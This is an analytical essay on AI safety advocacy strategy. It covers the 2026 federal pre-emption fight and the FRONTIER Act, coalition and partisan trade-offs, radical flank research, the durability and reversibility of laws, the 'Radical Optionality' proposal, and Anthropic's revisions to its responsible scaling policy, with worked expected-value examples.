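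Leicht objects that the advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions. He thinks the safety groups set out to defeat early deals because they expected growing public concern about AI to bring better terms later. They had also, in his view, committed themselves to the very broad alliance that defeated a proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. Most of its members, such as child-safety groups and labour unions, would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on frontier models, so a safety group that depends on them can't accept such a trade even if it likes the terms. Leicht fears that the movement's champions will end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

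He also thinks the campaign will lose the movement future allies. A politician who cares deeply about AI safety but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or privacy may see what happened to Trahan and decide to keep new ideas private.

Leicht admits that he liked the draft, that neither tactical choice was unreasonable, and that the draft would probably never have become law anyway. The timing also weakens one of his complaints, because the groups announced their advertisements before the text appeared and could hardly have weighed its safety provisions. But it supports his claim that the groups were already committed, since they opposed the trade before they could read what it offered.

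The groups gave reasons unrelated to pleasing allies. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that state lawmakers had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be a "generational mistake". The Tech Oversight Project (2026), another campaign group, pointed out that Congress has no record of passing comprehensive technology laws and updating them later, so any error would last. Bullock makes a similar argument about catastrophic risk: states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and a federal framework written in 2026 might stay in place while models became more dangerous.

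A group that cared only about catastrophic risk could therefore have rejected the draft with no allies to consider, so the refusal isn't clear evidence of a coalition cost. The content of the advertisements is somewhat better evidence. The advertisements led with suicides and shootings, even though lawyers disagreed about whether the draft would affect state laws on children and chatbots, and Carson acknowledged in a milder Boston Globe article that it did not ban every state AI law. But ARI may have chosen those themes because voters respond to them or because it cares about them, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

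Trahan also drew criticism from allies for working with a Republican. The Tech Oversight Project called the result a "MAGA-blessed AI deal", and Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) described resistance from the left in her own state. Opposition to the draft was also bipartisan. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from State Sen. Michael Moore's office, reports a letter against the pre-emption clause from legislators in 42 states. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican organised the letter with ARI.

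### What became of the draft

On July 23 the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares it with the draft. It relies on Bullock's account for the draft and, for the bill, on *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, and *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

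| | Draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier safety, cybersecurity, jobs, education and research | Frontier safety |
| State laws overridden | Laws that specifically regulate AI development | Laws on catastrophic risk, though ARI fears a wider effect |
| Length of pre-emption | Three years | No end date |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a breach of federal law | No way to report a breach of the new rules, according to ARI |

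Carson said he was pleased that the sponsors had dealt with some critical concerns. He still objected that pre-emption would begin immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to set up. Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, said advice from researchers, experts and civil society advocates had improved the bill.

These events count against the strongest version of Leicht's argument. The sponsors who had been pressured came back within two months with something closer to what Bullock had recommended, and ARI was willing to praise parts of it in public. But ARI did not endorse it, and permanent pre-emption is worse for the states than a three-year ban in at least one respect. Nobody can say how much the advertisements contributed, because Bullock and others were also calling for narrower pre-emption, without attacking anyone.

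The bill then stalled. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action by early September beyond referral to two House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In August, a staff member of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for federal and state safety laws, warned in Fortune (2026) that the dispute over pre-emption might hold up everything else. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

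### The Biden order as a partisan bet

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, thought safety advocates had been careless to push for the executive order. His rule was to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. He also advised groups to hire staff from both parties and to check that the open letters they signed insulted neither. An executive order can't have bipartisan sponsors, because the president signs it alone. Green-Lowe also thought the order achieved little, since a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and then release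 it anyway. Stronger safeguards would require legislation, and advocates had made that harder to pass by going around Congress.

One advocate replied that few people expected Congress to act soon, and that the order had made safety testing a familiar idea. But the same advocate believed the order had created lasting Republican opposition to a subject that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe doubted that the opposition would last. The Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were mainly waiting to learn the new administration's position.

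Events since then mostly support him. Trump signed an order in 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and three House Republicans sponsored the FRONTIER Act. But Bullock attributes the administration's change of position to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that Republicans changed their minds because the model frightened them, after advocates had failed to persuade them. Supporters of federal testing had lost more than a year by then.

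After Trump's election, many policy groups tried the opposite approach by promising that their proposals would beat China or secure American leadership. Leicht, in *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, warns that this can damage a group's standing with both parties. Republican officials notice when an organisation that has favoured regulation for years suddenly adopts their slogans, and any who thought of its staff as neutral experts now see them as political operators. If the group does win Republicans over, Democrats will remember when they return to power. Leicht thinks the most likely result is even worse, with the group failing to influence Republicans but still looking right-wing enough for Democrats to reject it.

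Groups that borrow a slogan can also end up helping policies they dislike. Leicht's example is the Trump administration's decision to drop Biden's limits on chip exports and allow large sales to the Middle East. Officials defended the decision by talking about winning the AI race, language that safety groups had helped make respectable.

Leicht makes an exception for groups whose real views fit the governing party's. He also concedes that someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly within a few years could dismiss most of his argument, since the next administration would then matter much less. Kokotajlo's probabilities, though, make it more likely that AI able to match top experts will arrive after the current presidential term, possibly under a Democrat. A group that wins Republican favour but turns Democrats hostile is therefore betting that such AI will arrive during this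 term, which is less likely, though help may be most urgent in that case.

Donors have party identities as well. Luke Muehlhauser oversaw AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work. He wrote that its main donor, the foundation Good Ventures, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. Muehlhauser thought this mattered little, because other donors had money available and good projects were scarcer than funding. A critic replied that people are less likely to start such projects if they know the biggest donor will refuse them.

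### How far voters divide by party

American voters were much less divided than these quarrels suggest, at least in 2025. In the Pew Research Center's June survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Gallup found the same year that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

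Pew found a wider gap when it asked whether people trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. About 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. With Trump in the White House, that difference may reflect opinions of Trump more than of AI.

This agreement could be fragile. The Blue Rose survey found that voters still care more about most issues than about AI, and people who care little about a subject often adopt their party's position once its leaders take one. All these polls also predate the fight over Trahan's draft. They show that a group could ask for safety rules in 2025 without offending either party's voters, but not that it can still do so after allying with one party's leaders.

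### When radicals share the cause

A moderate group can't control who else campaigns for its cause. Researchers call it a radical flank effect when an extreme group changes how people see the moderates in the same movement. The moderates may look more reasonable by comparison, or the public may decide the whole movement is dangerous.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how one group's demands and tactics affect support for a more moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in all. The researchers varied the description of the first group and kept the description of the moderates the same. When the first group used tactics such as destroying property, participants supported the moderates more, saw them as less radical and identified with them more closely. Radical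 demands alone did not have this effect.

The effect seems small outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The survey had no comparison group, so other news that month may have contributed. But support rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

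Other studies found that radicals hurt their own movements. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement that staged them and, in five of the six, for its cause as well. A survey happened to be under way when a riot broke out in Barcelona in 2016. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza used it to estimate that the violence cut support for 15-M, a broad Spanish protest movement against austerity, by 12 percentage points.

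These findings are compatible, because a radical group can make a moderate organisation more popular and their shared aim less popular. The moderates gain only if people can tell the two groups apart. Participants in the 2022 experiments could do so because they read a separate description of each group. A busy legislator may not distinguish between PauseAI, which wants to halt frontier development, and ARI, which wants audits and state laws. In that case, a violent act by a supposed supporter of a pause would be more likely to hurt ARI than to help it.

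The experiments also give little support to a common argument for blunt campaigning, that a demand to ban superintelligence makes a demand for audits look mild. A lawful campaign for a ban combines radical demands with ordinary tactics, and radical demands alone did not help the moderates in the experiments. But the participants were members of the public reading about familiar causes, and legislators negotiating a bill may treat an extreme proposal differently.

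### Quiet work and public campaigns

Some advocates try to avoid these problems by working inside institutions and staying out of public view. Muehlhauser thinks most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people who worked this way for years. His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, controls on chip exports, and companies' own safety policies. But he also called the lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk and encouraged people who expect a catastrophe to argue for that view loudly.

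In 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, argued that progress depends mostly on political will. Companies and governments already know of many useful precautions that they haven't adopted, such as compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. On this view, talking to a minister who has never heard the case will do more than publishing another research paper. Green-Lowe had counted about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in US AI governance, and CeSIA's head wanted at least as many advocates as researchers. The ratio doesn't measure how much an extra advocate would achieve. In one encouraging case, a single campaigner from the group ControlAI brought together Canadian members of parliament from several parties and prompted hearings on superintelligence.

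Quiet work also constrains an organisation, because the officials who give it access become allies it doesn't want to lose. CeSIA's head describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. The final text named no specific risk, for fear that officials who disagreed about one would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then refused to sign and sent its own submission. It searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that about 7% raised concerns such as losing control of AI, and fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or anything comparable. Some of the other organisations probably kept quiet for tactical reasons, but many may not share the fear. CeSIA's head admits an interest in the argument, since the think tank does the kind of work that the essay recommends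 funding.

Officials who adopt a measure without accepting the reason for it may abandon it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. The Biden order and the limits on chip exports fit this pattern. The American safety institute does not. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it CAISI, and legislators from both parties later proposed enlarging it. Its staff had made themselves useful to people who did not share the original reasons for creating it.

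CeSIA's head suggests that organisations divide the work, with some keeping their access to officials and others speaking bluntly from outside. This reduces the harm to each organisation, as long as officials don't treat them all as one movement.

### What the allies bought

Leicht's critics have a strong reply: the safety groups would have had nothing to bargain with if they had worked alone. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, the opposition went far beyond people worried about catastrophe. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the Institute for Family Studies alongside the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Consumer Federation of America. After the Senate dropped the ban, technology companies tried to put pre-emption into a must-pass defence bill. In December, Bloomberg Government's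 *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that they appeared to have failed.

Obernolte supported the ban, which Bullock says would have replaced state laws with essentially nothing. If it had passed, the industry would have gained pre-emption without conceding anything. A year later, Obernolte put his name to a draft that included licensed auditors and a federal regulator, because he needed a Democrat's support. So the alliance that could not accept the draft probably helped to put the safety provisions in it.

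Leicht answers that the movement should have more than one alliance. If safety organisations had different politics, one could negotiate over a draft like Trahan's while another fought it. CeSIA's head instead recommends a single coalition, citing the campaign against nuclear weapons that united hundreds of organisations behind one demand and won the Nobel Peace Prize. That campaign got its treaty, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined. Separate organisations also have a weakness, since a legislator can pick whichever asks for least and call the result the safety movement's choice.

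Whether a safety group should stay loyal to its allies depends partly on timelines. Suppose the group values the existing state laws at 20 points, a federal deal on offer now at 50, a better law some years later at 100, and no laws at all at zero. If it breaks with its allies to support the deal, the deal has a 30% chance of passing, but there is also a 20% chance that the weakened alliance lets Congress cancel the state laws without replacing them. If the group stays loyal, the state laws survive and the better law has a 15% chance of passing.

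Support the deal: 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 25

Stay with the allies: 0.15 × 100 + 0.85 × 20 = 32

Loyalty is the better choice here. But if transformative AI arrives before the better law has time to work, that law may be worth only 40 points, and staying with the allies would then be worth 23. A group that expects transformative AI soon therefore has reason to take the deal, while its allies, who mostly worry about ongoing harms, still have reason to wait.

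## Whether a policy bet can be undone

A safety group that accepts a federal deal now, instead of waiting for a better law, risks being stuck with the deal. Someone who regrets buying Nvidia shares can sell them the same day and lose only what they have fallen. With a law, there are three things to ask:

- Can legislators repeal the rule?
- Can anyone reverse its effects?
- Can the people who campaigned for it change position without a penalty?

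Repealing a law may not undo its effects. If a state repealed a licensing law for AI developers, companies could stop applying for licences at once, but the repeal wouldn't create the start-ups that the law had deterred. Going without a rule can have lasting effects too. A government can ban the release of dangerous models next year, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have already downloaded. Officials may also take a campaigner's next proposal less seriously if she turns against a law she championed.

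### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions about developing natural areas. A forest's owner can wait a year before cutting it down, but she can't undo the cutting. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a planner who doesn't mind risk should require more than a positive expected benefit before developing, because going ahead now means she can't use what she learns later.

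Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, a company that builds today expects a profit of $600. A company that waits a year and builds only if the price rises expects $773 in today's money, so waiting is worth an extra $173. But if the company could sell the factory back for $1,600 after a year, it would do better to build at once, with an expected profit of $827.

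A law on AI can present the same choice. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some risk from AI is real. The public gains 10 points from a law passed now if the risk is real and loses 6 if it isn't. If legislators can repeal the law once they see their mistake, the public loses only 2. If they wait until they know whether the risk is real, they never pass the law by mistake, but it comes later and does less good.

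Act now, with no chance of repeal: 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.2

Act now, with repeal possible: 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6

Wait, if a late law still gains 7: 0.3 × 7 = 2.1

Wait, if a late law gains only 4: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

The possibility of repeal makes an otherwise bad bet reasonable, but waiting is better still if a later law would keep more than about 5.3 of the 10 points. People who agree on every other number can therefore disagree about acting now. Someone who expects transformative AI within three years may think a later law would be nearly worthless, while someone who expects it in 2045 may think a few years' delay would do little harm.

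The example assumes that legislators who wait will pass the law if the risk becomes clear. If the chance of that is only 60%, waiting is worth at most 1.26, less than acting now with repeal possible. The example also assumes that they would repeal a mistaken law. If the chance of repeal is only one in five, a mistake loses 5.2 points on average and acting now is worth −0.64.

### How long laws last

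The figure of one in five may not be too pessimistic. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied how long policies survive, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). Popular laws differ from unpopular ones in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of passing a law by comparing the two. Freitas-Groff therefore examined more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. The outcome of such a close vote is largely luck, so later differences between policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed are probably due to the result itself.

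If a policy passed a referendum, its chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later rose by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the losing policies had passed on a later attempt, usually within the first few decades, and little changed after that.

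The pattern was much the same for important and unimportant policies. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters came to like the policies or that the policies generated their own support. The best-fitting explanation was that people stopped paying attention after the vote. If that is right, a law can stay in force for decades after voters would have stopped choosing it. Charities that fund policy campaigns had typically assumed that a win was worth about five extra years of the policy. The study suggests a figure many times higher, which increases both the value of passing a good law and the harm of passing a bad one.

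A campaign loss is easier to undo than a win. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that places where a local land conservation proposal barely failed later held about 0.5 more such referendums. Advocates who lose narrowly often try again, as Senator Wiener did in California.

State referendums provide only limited evidence about AI. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of Congressional legislation and foreign referendums, but bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. He also measured whether a policy was in force, not whether it still mattered. A rule written for the AI models of 2026 could still be in force in 2040 but apply to nothing that anyone uses.

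The European Union's AI Act seems to be a counterexample. It became law in 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due to start.

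So legislators can soften a major AI law within two years. But they postponed these duties without repealing them, and in the same amendment they banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The Act would still count as in force by Freitas-Groff's measure. The delay also gave companies less reason to take the next deadline seriously, which no later vote can reverse. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that ignored the deadline faced no penalty.

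Attention may explain both results. Freitas-Groff found that policies likely to attract more interest after the vote were somewhat less persistent, and interest in AI regulation has kept growing. If a duty costs large companies money every month, well-funded people will work to change it. A rule that burdens people who aren't organised, or who don't know about it, could last much longer.

Legislators can also give a law an end date, so that it lapses unless its supporters win another vote. This makes a mistaken law easier to undo but also puts a good one at risk. The US ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. But Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that had been due to expire.

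### Preparing to regulate

If laws are hard to undo and delay is costly, a government could build up its ability to regulate before deciding what to require. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose doing this on a very large scale. Christoph Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, and Charlie Bullock, who analysed the Great American AI Act, works there. They start from four assumptions:

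- Transformative AI may well arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so a government that waits for the technology to arrive will be too late.

They would first have companies publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details, such as test results, to a government office. They write that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Companies accepted the basic idea, but the rule ended with Biden's executive order on AI. Independent audits would come next. The law would protect employees who reported a serious danger to the government, even if their company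 had broken no law. Governments would also test models themselves, hire more experts than they currently need, and write security standards for AI developers.

Winter and Bullock want rules that officials can update quickly. They argue that if Governor Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, its threshold of $100 million in training costs would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025. That month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. California would have needed a new law to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster. But Winter and Bullock note that the fixed threshold was probably there to reassure start-ups. A rule that officials can easily change is less reassuring to people who fear it will one day apply to them.

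The essay opposes broad pre-emption for similar reasons. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so if it cancelled state AI laws without replacing them, it probably wouldn't reverse the decision or pass many AI laws of its own soon afterwards. Winter and Bullock would let Congress override particular state laws once it has settled on a federal approach to the same problem.

These powers come with safeguards. Elected officials would supervise the agencies, and legislators would limit how much authority they hand over. The essay deliberately leaves out any expansion of emergency powers. It suggests that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

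Winter and Bullock use "radical" to describe the effort involved. They think governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital, because even a 5% chance that a measure improves the arrival of transformative AI would be worth many times what they spent on it. The argument is fairly convincing for money, since a few hundred million dollars is small compared with what is at stake. It is weaker for political capital, because a senator who spends hers on a hiring reform may have none left for an audit law, and knowing that a measure has a 5% chance of success doesn't help her choose between them.

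### Three objections

Some of these measures suit the AI industry, which is a reason to be suspicious of them. Winter and Bullock themselves say that the measures would burden companies very little and that leading companies have asked for some of them. Companies could keep building more powerful models while governments hired staff and read reports. Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support these measures and keep campaigning for more, because a ban or a strict licensing system has no realistic chance of passing soon.

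This is a good reply as long as light rules don't make strong ones harder to pass. A legislator who has voted for transparency may feel that she has dealt with AI. Regulating may also get harder while the government waits, because the companies are getting richer and can spend more on elections. But reports and whistleblowers could provide evidence that persuades legislators to go further.

The second objection is that governments will misuse the new powers. Bullock (2026), writing in the newsletter AI Frontiers, admits he can't rule this out but argues that powers to gather information and hire experts do not lend themselves to abuse. Clark, in *Import AI 456*, agrees with all of the essay's recommendations, several of which resemble his own no-regret list, but warns that a determined government can turn a power into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined.

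Winter and Bullock describe a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic, Clark's employer, for its position in a contract negotiation. The case exposes a weakness in their main safeguard, supervision by the White House, which offers no protection when the White House itself misuses these powers. A reader of Bullock's article added that the Supreme Court had just ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now fire at will. Still, the danger varies a great deal between measures. A president could probably do little harm with a protected channel for whistleblowers, but more with a power to block models.

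People who favour precaution object that some harms from AI can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher's forest example supports them, because the irreversible step there was developing the forest, not holding off. By the same reasoning, a temporary limit on training could preserve options that releasing a dangerous model might eliminate.

This can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose that the risk, if real, has a one in ten chance of causing an irreversible loss of 200 points before legislators learn enough to act. A law passed now would prevent that loss, so if the risk is real, the gain from acting now is 30 instead of 10. Acting now is then worth 4.8 (0.3 × 30 − 0.7 × 6) even if legislators can never repeal the law, while waiting is still worth at most 2.1.

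Winter and Bullock accept that a small chance of extinction could in theory outweigh a large ordinary benefit. But they doubt that limits on AI in democracies would reduce the danger, because authoritarian countries would probably carry on developing it. They add that AI might also prevent catastrophes, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, so forgoing it could be irreversible too. They ultimately rely on a rough rule that new technologies have usually benefited society, but that record is weak evidence about a technology that is supposed to be at least as important as the industrial revolution. A preview version of the essay listed as a formal assumption that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. The published version omits this assumption from the list, but much of the case against precaution still seems to depend on it.

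The hardest question for their proposal is when to stop preparing and start regulating. Bullock concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become dangerous enough, and another of his readers called this the harder problem. The essay suggests rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs. For example, a legislature could decide now that safeguards will become compulsory once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic tried for more than two years to run itself by such rules.

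### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out what safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the safeguards fell behind. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the change that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The federal government had also done little about safety, and no company could meet some of the later requirements alone.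 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's trouble with thresholds weakens the case for any plan to wait and learn. In the worked example, if the evidence is right only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 1.4, less than the 1.6 from acting now, even if a late law gains 7 and the legislature can repeal its mistakes.

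The main changes, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe them, were these:

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause, unless a competitor has gone ahead without similar safeguards | No commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by foreign states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in place | In force | Kept |
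| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | Published goals that are not binding |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an assessment of overall risk every three to six months |

The exception for competitors matters to the argument over whether Anthropic broke its promise. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A later version allowed this whenever a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed a danger threshold or was about to. A careful reader could have seen that the promise was conditional, but many people took it as binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

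Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to accept most of it. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to play down the risks of its own models. Williams and Freund think it was better to drop the promise openly, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

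The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thinks Anthropic was right to admit that the promise would not hold. He argues that the company should still face consequences, because people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. One senior employee had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would eventually force a pause, and Habryka opened a prediction market on this. By April 2026 the market put the chance at about zero. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and agrees with dropping it, but he thinks Anthropic should never have published it.

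Holden Karnofsky, who has the $5,000 bet with Caplan, led the revision at Anthropic. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, because companies that expect punishment for every change will be afraid to admit mistakes. His argument is fair for details such as which tests to run, but less persuasive for the promise to pause, because nobody has a reason to rely on a promise that a company can drop whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

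### Does a broken promise cost more than none?

Political scientists have tested a similar situation in foreign policy. In a survey experiment published in 2007, Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict. People disapproved more if the president had first threatened to intervene, even though the president stayed out in both cases. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz later found that this added disapproval shrank when the president explained that new information had changed the decision. Anthropic offered that kind of explanation, which may have helped with readers such as Williams and Freund.

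But these experiments leave out what the promise achieved before it was broken. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and eleven companies have now followed Anthropic. California, New York and the EU later required such policies by law. Those laws remain in force even though Anthropic has withdrawn the promise that helped inspire them.

Whether the company itself gains from making the promise and then breaking it depends on timing. Suppose the promise raises its influence with people who care about safety from 50 points to 70, and breaking it after two and a half years cuts this to 40. The company gains 20 points a year until then, or 50 in all. After that it loses 10 a year compared with never having promised, so it stays ahead for another five years. But if the most important decisions about AI come in those five years, as Anthropic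 expects, influence then is worth more than influence in 2024, and the promise could become a net loss much sooner. The people who took jobs at Anthropic or defended it because of the promise also bear part of the loss, as does any other company that wants to make a believable promise.

The clearest sign of lost trust came in November 2026, when *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. It said the company "has quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concluded that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. The signatories include MIRI's Nate Soares, who wants AI development stopped, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of speeding it up. The Center for AI Safety, which led the campaign, reported in its newsletter that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week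 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced the February change on its website and newspapers covered it widely. The statement also combines several complaints, so nobody can tell how many people would have signed if Anthropic had kept its promise or never made one. Investors don't seem to have been put off. The day after the statement came out, Anthropic went public and raised more than $81 billion, a record.

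By then the company had already slowed its own development. In September, Amodei had called for slower progress in AI capabilities (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin the main training of its next model until January at the earliest, at least six weeks later than planned (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The company wanted the time to improve its security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026).

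Amodei called a six-week pause very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may also have affected the price that day, but the rise gives no sign that investors expected the delay to cost the company much.

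A delay like this is easier to undo than a promise. Anthropic can start training in January or wait longer, and Amodei says it will wait if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety. People outside the company can't plan around the delay as they did around the old commitment. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit his mistake if Anthropic ever took an extended pause that did the company real harm, but he did not say how many weeks the pause would have to last.

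## Choosing and sizing policy bets

Anthropic can end its training delay at any time, but a campaign group that has used up its reputation on a law can't recover it by changing its mind. Before starting, the group needs a rough idea of how likely AI must be to arrive early for the bet to be worthwhile.

Suppose the group has time for only one of two policies. One is a no-regret policy, such as training officials to test AI models, which is worth 3 points whether transformative AI comes soon or late. The other suits only short timelines, like the extreme lab security that Clark described, and is worth 10 points if AI comes soon. If AI comes late, it achieves nothing and the group loses c points, its reputational and strategic cost. If p is the probability that AI comes soon, the short-timelines policy is better when

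10p − c(1 − p) > 3

or, rearranged,

p > (3 + c) / (10 + c)

If c is 0, p has to exceed 30%, and if c is 4, it has to exceed 50%. The group has to guess c, whereas an investor knows that the most she can lose on a share is what she paid for it.

The formula assumes the no-regret policy is equally useful whether AI comes soon or late, but Clark feared that such policies would be far from adequate if AI came soon. The table shows how high p must be if he is right. In every column, the no-regret policy is still worth 3 if AI comes late.

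| Cost if AI comes late (c) | No-regret policy worth 3 if AI comes soon | Worth 1 if AI comes soon | Worth nothing if AI comes soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 25% | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 44% | 41% |
| 11 | 67% | 61% | 58% |

With c at 4, the threshold falls only from 50% to 41% even if Clark's fear is right and the no-regret policy turns out to be useless if AI comes soon. The group then gains 10 points instead of 7 if AI comes soon, but it still gives up 3 points and loses another 4 if AI comes late. The threshold falls much further if early AI also raises the value of the stronger policy. If that policy is worth 30 points and the no-regret policy nothing, p has to exceed only 19%.

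Kokotajlo's 28% chance that AI will match top experts during the current presidential term falls between the thresholds of 19% and 41%. Two people could accept his figure and still disagree about the policy because one values the policy at 30 points and the other at 10. For a policy that would also help if such AI arrived in the following term, p rises to 63%, which is above every threshold in the table except 67%. An advocate may therefore gain more from designing a policy that stays useful for longer than from arguing about when such AI will arrive.

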